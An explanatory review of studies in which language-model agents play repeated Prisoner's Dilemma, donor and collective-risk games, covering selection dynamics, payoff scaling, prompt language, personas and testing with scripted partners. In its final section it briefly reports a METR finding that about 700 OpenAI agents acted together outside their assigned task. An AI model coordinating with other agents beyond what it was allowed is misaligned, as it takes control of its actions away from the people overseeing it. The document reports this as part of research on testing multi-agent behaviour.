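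### How experimenters impose selection

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) copied whole agents, giving more copies to strategies that scored better. They ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, in which language models made almost 32,000 decisions. Six of the tournaments started with 24 players: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google Gemini model and ten classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. In each of five phases, every player played every other. To set a strategy's new number of copies, they divided its average payoff per move by the average across strategies, squared the result, multiplied it by the current number of copies and rounded. Squaring strengthens selection, so a strategy whose payoff is 20% above average grows by 44% before rounding.

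Each match had a fixed probability of ending after each round, which the prompt disclosed. The payoffs were the conventional 5, 3, 1 and 0, so steady mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium only if the chance of another round is at least 1/2, compared with 1/3 in the running game. This condition is met when the probability of ending is 10% or 25%, but not when it is 75%. The table shows the results for the newer pair of models.

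| Chance that a match ends after each round | Cooperation by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cooperation by GPT-4o mini | Final copies of Gemini | Final copies of GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini's behaviour changed in the direction theory predicts, while GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation made least sense. In the 75% tournament, the only survivors besides Gemini were eight copies of suspicious tit-for-tat, which also opens with defection. GPT-4o mini died out even though it averaged 2.17 points per move, close to Gemini's 2.21. It played only in the early phases, when there were still cooperators, whereas Gemini's average includes the later phases, when nearly everyone defected.

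In the 25% tournament, no strategy gained or lost a single copy. Payne and Alloui-Cros call this setting a sweet spot for stability, but rounding may explain much of that stability. A strategy with two copies had to do about 12% better than average to gain a third, and about 13% worse than average to lose one. They also ran each main condition only once, so the tournaments don't show how much results vary between runs.

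The seventh tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and removed most of the classic strategies. Payne and Alloui-Cros described each model as if it were a memory-one strategy, by recording how often it cooperated after each possible outcome of the previous round.

| Model | After both cooperated | After it cooperated, other defected | After it defected, other cooperated | After both defected |
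|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 99% | 63% | 65% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | almost 100% | 47% | 32% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99% | 9% | 16% | 15% |

The three models behave almost identically as long as nobody defects. Against a permanent defector in the running game, a player with Claude's probabilities would cooperate in 51% of rounds and lose 0.51 a round. A player with GPT's probabilities would lose 0.24 a round, and one with Gemini's would lose 0.14. The probabilities also vary between tournaments. After being exploited, GPT-4o mini cooperated 47% of the time in this tournament but only about 16% of the time in the 10% tournament, where most of its opponents were classic strategies.

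### Strategies that models write in advance

Selection experiments with language models began before these tournaments. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes, 2024) used the Donor Game, in which a player can give something up to help another player. The recipient may never have a chance to repay it, so a donor has to rely on a reputation for generosity. According to Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), cooperation was highest with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

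Richard Willis and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma rather than play it. They requested aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies. The models turned these into computer programs, which then competed in a simulated population. Aggressive strategies took over less often than they would have by chance.

Zúñiga Bolívar repeated this procedure with four newer models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, and two from Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model wrote 75 strategies for each of three prompts. One described the game directly, another disguised it as a real situation such as a trade negotiation, and the third asked the model to criticise and rewrite its first attempt. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds.

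The population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes, and every agent picked a random strategy of its own type for each match. Agents with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied, and each copy replaced a randomly chosen agent, until only one attitude was left. If payoffs made no difference, an attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. The table averages Zúñiga Bolívar's results over the 12 combinations of model and prompt, with 500 runs for each.

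| Aggressive agents at the start | Random mistakes | Aggressive takeovers expected by chance | Average share of aggressive takeovers | Range across models and prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 12 | none | 33% | 13% | 2–27% |
| 4 of 12 | 10% of moves | 33% | 29% | 14–40% |
| 8 of 12 | none | 67% | 42% | 12–65% |
| 8 of 12 | 10% of moves | 67% | 65% | 52–77% |

Selection works strongly against aggressive strategies when no moves go wrong, but when one move in ten does, these strategies take over almost as often as they would by chance. Mistakes may hurt cooperative strategies most because a wrong move interrupts cooperation, as when two tit-for-tat players start retaliating in turn.

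Individual runs are hard to predict even when the share of runs each type wins is stable. With Claude's strategies from the direct prompt and a balanced start, cooperative and neutral agents each won about half the runs. Which type won matters little in practice, because the two cooperated with each other almost all the time. All 500 runs used the same 75 strategies and repeated only the selection, so they can't show how much the result would change if the model wrote a new set.

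Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that a model's provider predicts the outcome better than its generation does. When aggressive agents started in the majority and there were no mistakes, the prompt mattered at least as much as the model. The average share of aggressive takeovers ranged from 32% to 53% between models and from about 24% to 51% between prompts. Claude's share rose from 12% to 59% when it criticised and rewrote its strategies.

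*Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) extended the comparison to models from four Chinese laboratories (Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1), again with 500 runs per condition. This time one model, GPT-5.4 Mini, turned all the strategies into programs, so differences in coding ability could not affect the result. With the direct prompt, a balanced start and no mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 1% of runs with strategies from Qwen3-Max and in 9% with those from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The average across the four models was 5%, the same as for the four American models, so knowing a model's country of origin would not have helped to predict the outcome.

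The aggressive strategies that cooperated least were also among the least successful. Qwen3-Max's aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, and they earned less than half as much as its cooperative ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated in 41% of moves even against each other, and they took over in 14% of runs under the same conditions. An analyst therefore can't compare models by the label "aggressive" alone, because one model's aggressive strategies may behave quite differently from another's.

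### The same game with different results

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number leaves its equilibria unchanged, and the replicator equation predicts the same path at a different speed. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a change affects how language models play. Five models each played the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of themselves, for a total of 10,000 games of ten rounds. The researchers multiplied the payoffs by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. The table gives each model's lowest and highest average cooperation across these scales, with 200 games per model at each scale.

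| Model | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The models knew how many rounds there would be, so the standard argument, which works backward from the last round, predicts defection in every round. On average, none of them came close to this. They also responded differently to the size of the payoffs. Grok mostly defected when the payoffs were tiny and cooperated when they were larger, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as they grew. These changes partly cancelled out, so the average cooperation rate across all five models varied by only 15 percentage points.

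Larger payoffs strengthen selection in finite populations where agents imitate one another. In simulations by Han and colleagues, multiplying the payoffs by 1,000 instead of 0.01 made the "always defect" strategy more common under all 80 combinations of settings. But the language models' play shifted away from "always defect" overall, mainly because of GPT and Grok. A model's response to larger payoffs therefore can't be used to predict which strategies selection would favour at those payoffs.

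Translating the prompt also changed the results. Han and colleagues used English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic, and found that within each model, the effect of payoff scale was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The most cooperative language differed from model to model. However, the Arabic and Chinese prompts described the payoffs as penalties but told the agents to maximise their reward, so wording could explain some of the differences. An earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in English and Vietnamese, and also found that the language sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model.

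Telling agents what character they have can have the opposite of the intended effect. Han and colleagues told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest payoff scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini behaved as instructed, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more as selfish agents, by 68 and 30 percentage points respectively.

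Han and colleagues leave the cause open, but the models may have misread the payoffs, which were presented as penalties to minimise. A model that mistook them for rewards would still see a Prisoner's Dilemma, but with the two options swapped, so what the researchers counted as cooperation would look like the selfish choice. The researchers confirmed that they had scored the choices correctly, but not that the models understood the game.

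*How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) used fuller descriptions of character. Four small open models took the roles of 20 invented people in conversations with GPT-4.1 mini, across 160 sessions of 15 rounds each. After talking, each side chose to split or steal, with the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Both split in about 74% of rounds. Kind and dutiful characters cooperated most, and analytical ones exploited their partner most, though there were only two of these. How much character mattered depended on the model, since two of the four split almost regardless of the character they were given.

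A few agents that never cooperate can also lower cooperation among the rest. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies*, placed persistent defectors, five by default, in a population of 104. Average cooperation over three repetitions of a five-round game fell from 95.4% to 83.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 77.9% to 65.4% with GLM-4.7. These figures include the defectors. If there were five defectors and all agents played equally often, the ordinary GPT-5.5 agents cooperated about 87% of the time, a fall of about 8 points.

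If the ordinary agents met partners at random and stopped cooperating only with the defectors, their cooperation rate would have fallen by at most about 5 points. The actual fall was larger, which suggests that some of them also cooperated less with each other, although three repetitions are too few to establish this.

Chen and colleagues also report that in a simulated financial crisis, one extremist among 104 agents shifted opinions almost as far as ten did. But they measured this shift against the agents' opinions before any discussion, not against their opinions after a discussion without extremists. The agents might have become more alarmed simply by discussing the crisis, which would also explain why the number of extremists made so little difference.

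### Cooperation that ignores the incentives

The studies of payoff size and character show that models react to details that should not matter. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) tests whether they also react to details that should matter, using 3,950 games with five models, mostly with ten games per condition.

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a known risk that everyone loses everything. If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each keeps an average of 36 when the risk is 10% and 4 when it is 90%. So reaching the target benefits the group only when the risk is above 50%.

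When six copies of the same model played together, four of the five models contributed about 20 each at every risk level above zero. Four of the models also contributed when there was no risk, which could only waste money. Huynh and colleagues then told the agents that only their own final payoff mattered. The table shows average contributions per player.

| Model | No risk, standard prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
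|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |
| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Stating the goal stopped most of the wasteful contributions when there was no risk. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its full share at high risk. A very cautious player might reasonably contribute 20 to avoid even a 10% chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain contributing when there is no risk.

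Lack of understanding isn't a full explanation either. When asked in separate questions which plan would earn more, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly at each level of risk, but their contributions in the game hardly changed from one level to another. An analyst who relied on a model's answers about a game would predict its play badly.

"Without adaptation" is too strong a description of these agents, because they respond to what other players do, though in simple ways that take little account of the level of risk. Huynh and colleagues paired each model with five scripted partners who always gave the same amount. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in contributions, while the level of risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. For a player who always made the best reply, risk would have explained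 half of the variation.

These simple responses could still make a group fail. Qwen usually contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so its groups almost always narrowly missed the target. Groups of only Gemini players always succeeded, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

Huynh and colleagues used the payoffs from such mixed games to calculate which model would spread if agents imitated those who earned more. In a population of six, which is a single group, selection favoured Qwen because it contributed less than the other group members. At 90% risk, groups chosen by this process reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups of models picked at random. In a population of 30, where agents met in randomly formed groups, selection favoured Gemini at 50% and 90% risk. The switch from Qwen to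 Gemini occurred at a population of seven or eight.

Extortion likewise did well only in very small populations, where a strategy can spread just by outscoring its neighbours. But a larger population doesn't guarantee cooperation. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Willis and colleagues in which imitation drove larger groups towards selfish play. Willis and colleagues enlarged the group sharing the risk, whereas Huynh and colleagues increased only the number of groups. They also cite Luis Celiktemel and colleagues, who let the agents' prompts evolve and found that selection between individuals led to defection, while selection between groups kept the prompts cooperative.

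### Which parts of the theory apply

An agent that barely adjusts to incentives is more like a fixed strategy in an evolving population than a learner. Results about memory loss, exploration and payoff correlation therefore apply less directly to deployed language models. They are still relevant when models train together, and perhaps when agents rewrite their own instructions after each contract. In other cases, the important changes happen when a developer releases a new model or a customer switches to one.

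The choice of model then matters more, because it sets the strategy of many agents at once. Suppose a population plays the running game with ten expected rounds, and 70% of its agents use the same model, which behaves like tit-for-tat. If an update makes this model cooperate unconditionally, the share of unconditional cooperators immediately passes 63%, the threshold above which a lone defector does better than everyone else. In the earlier examples, a population could reach this threshold only through a long series of chance changes.

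Some evidence suggests that models' behaviour is not completely fixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced its cooperation from 85% to 2% as the chance of another round fell. Huynh and colleagues did not find this kind of adjustment in most of their models, but they tested only one game and five inexpensive models, including versions of Qwen and Grok without extended reasoning. They also note that reasoning models can contribute less in similar games, so better reasoning might make agents more responsive but less cooperative.

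In 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic behaviour among frontier AI systems. The language-model experiments described here could hardly have revealed chaos, because most of the games lasted five to fifteen rounds and the simulated populations of 12 always stopped changing once one attitude had taken over.

Long runs that end differently would not prove chaos, because language models usually choose their words partly at random, and this can separate two runs even if the underlying dynamics are stable. To test for chaos, researchers could remove this randomness, change a single early move and check whether the difference between the runs keeps growing. They would also have to rule out that the runs had settled at different fixed points, as the delivery robots did when they divided up the doors.

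### Testing agents with unfamiliar partners

A test of one agent cannot show what several will do together. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that in July about 700 OpenAI agents had acted together outside their assigned task.

Testing a model with copies of itself is only a partial remedy. Gemini always succeeded with its own copies, but most of its groups failed with one different partner. Qwen's results with its own copies were misleadingly poor, since five Qwen players usually reached the target when a single Grok player joined them and contributed more than its share. Huynh and colleagues also cite *CoopEval*, a 2026 benchmark by Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues, which found that repeated play supports cooperation less well when the players differ.

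Groups with the same success rate can also keep very different amounts. All-Gemini and all-Grok groups both reached the target in every game, but Gemini players kept an average of 20 units each, while Grok players kept only 5 because they went on contributing after the pool was full.

Such faults are easier to identify with scripted partners, because researchers can calculate the best possible reply. A player in this game has 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, so a computer can check them all. The models played 186 of 1,000 games with scripted partners perfectly. In all 186, the best reply was to contribute an equal share, which most models did anyway.

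A model that doesn't know its partners are scripted may have good reason to contribute early on, in case they respond. Huynh and colleagues therefore also counted what each model contributed after it could no longer affect the outcome. Qwen wasted 12.1 units per game this way when its partners never contributed, and Grok wasted 16.2 when its partners always contributed 4. These contributions would be mistakes whatever the model believed about its partners, although some may have been arithmetic errors, since the prompt listed past contributions without adding them up.

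Developers can't test every combination of partners. Five models can fill six places in 210 ways, and 20 models in 177,100, even with the prompt and language fixed. Developers can instead test the agent against partners that each put a different kind of pressure on it. Huynh and colleagues' scripts exposed Qwen's failure to pay in the last round and Grok's overpayment. A partner that cooperates until the last round and then stops would also have exposed the weakness of Gemini's exact split, and developers wouldn't have needed to know which rival models Gemini would meet.
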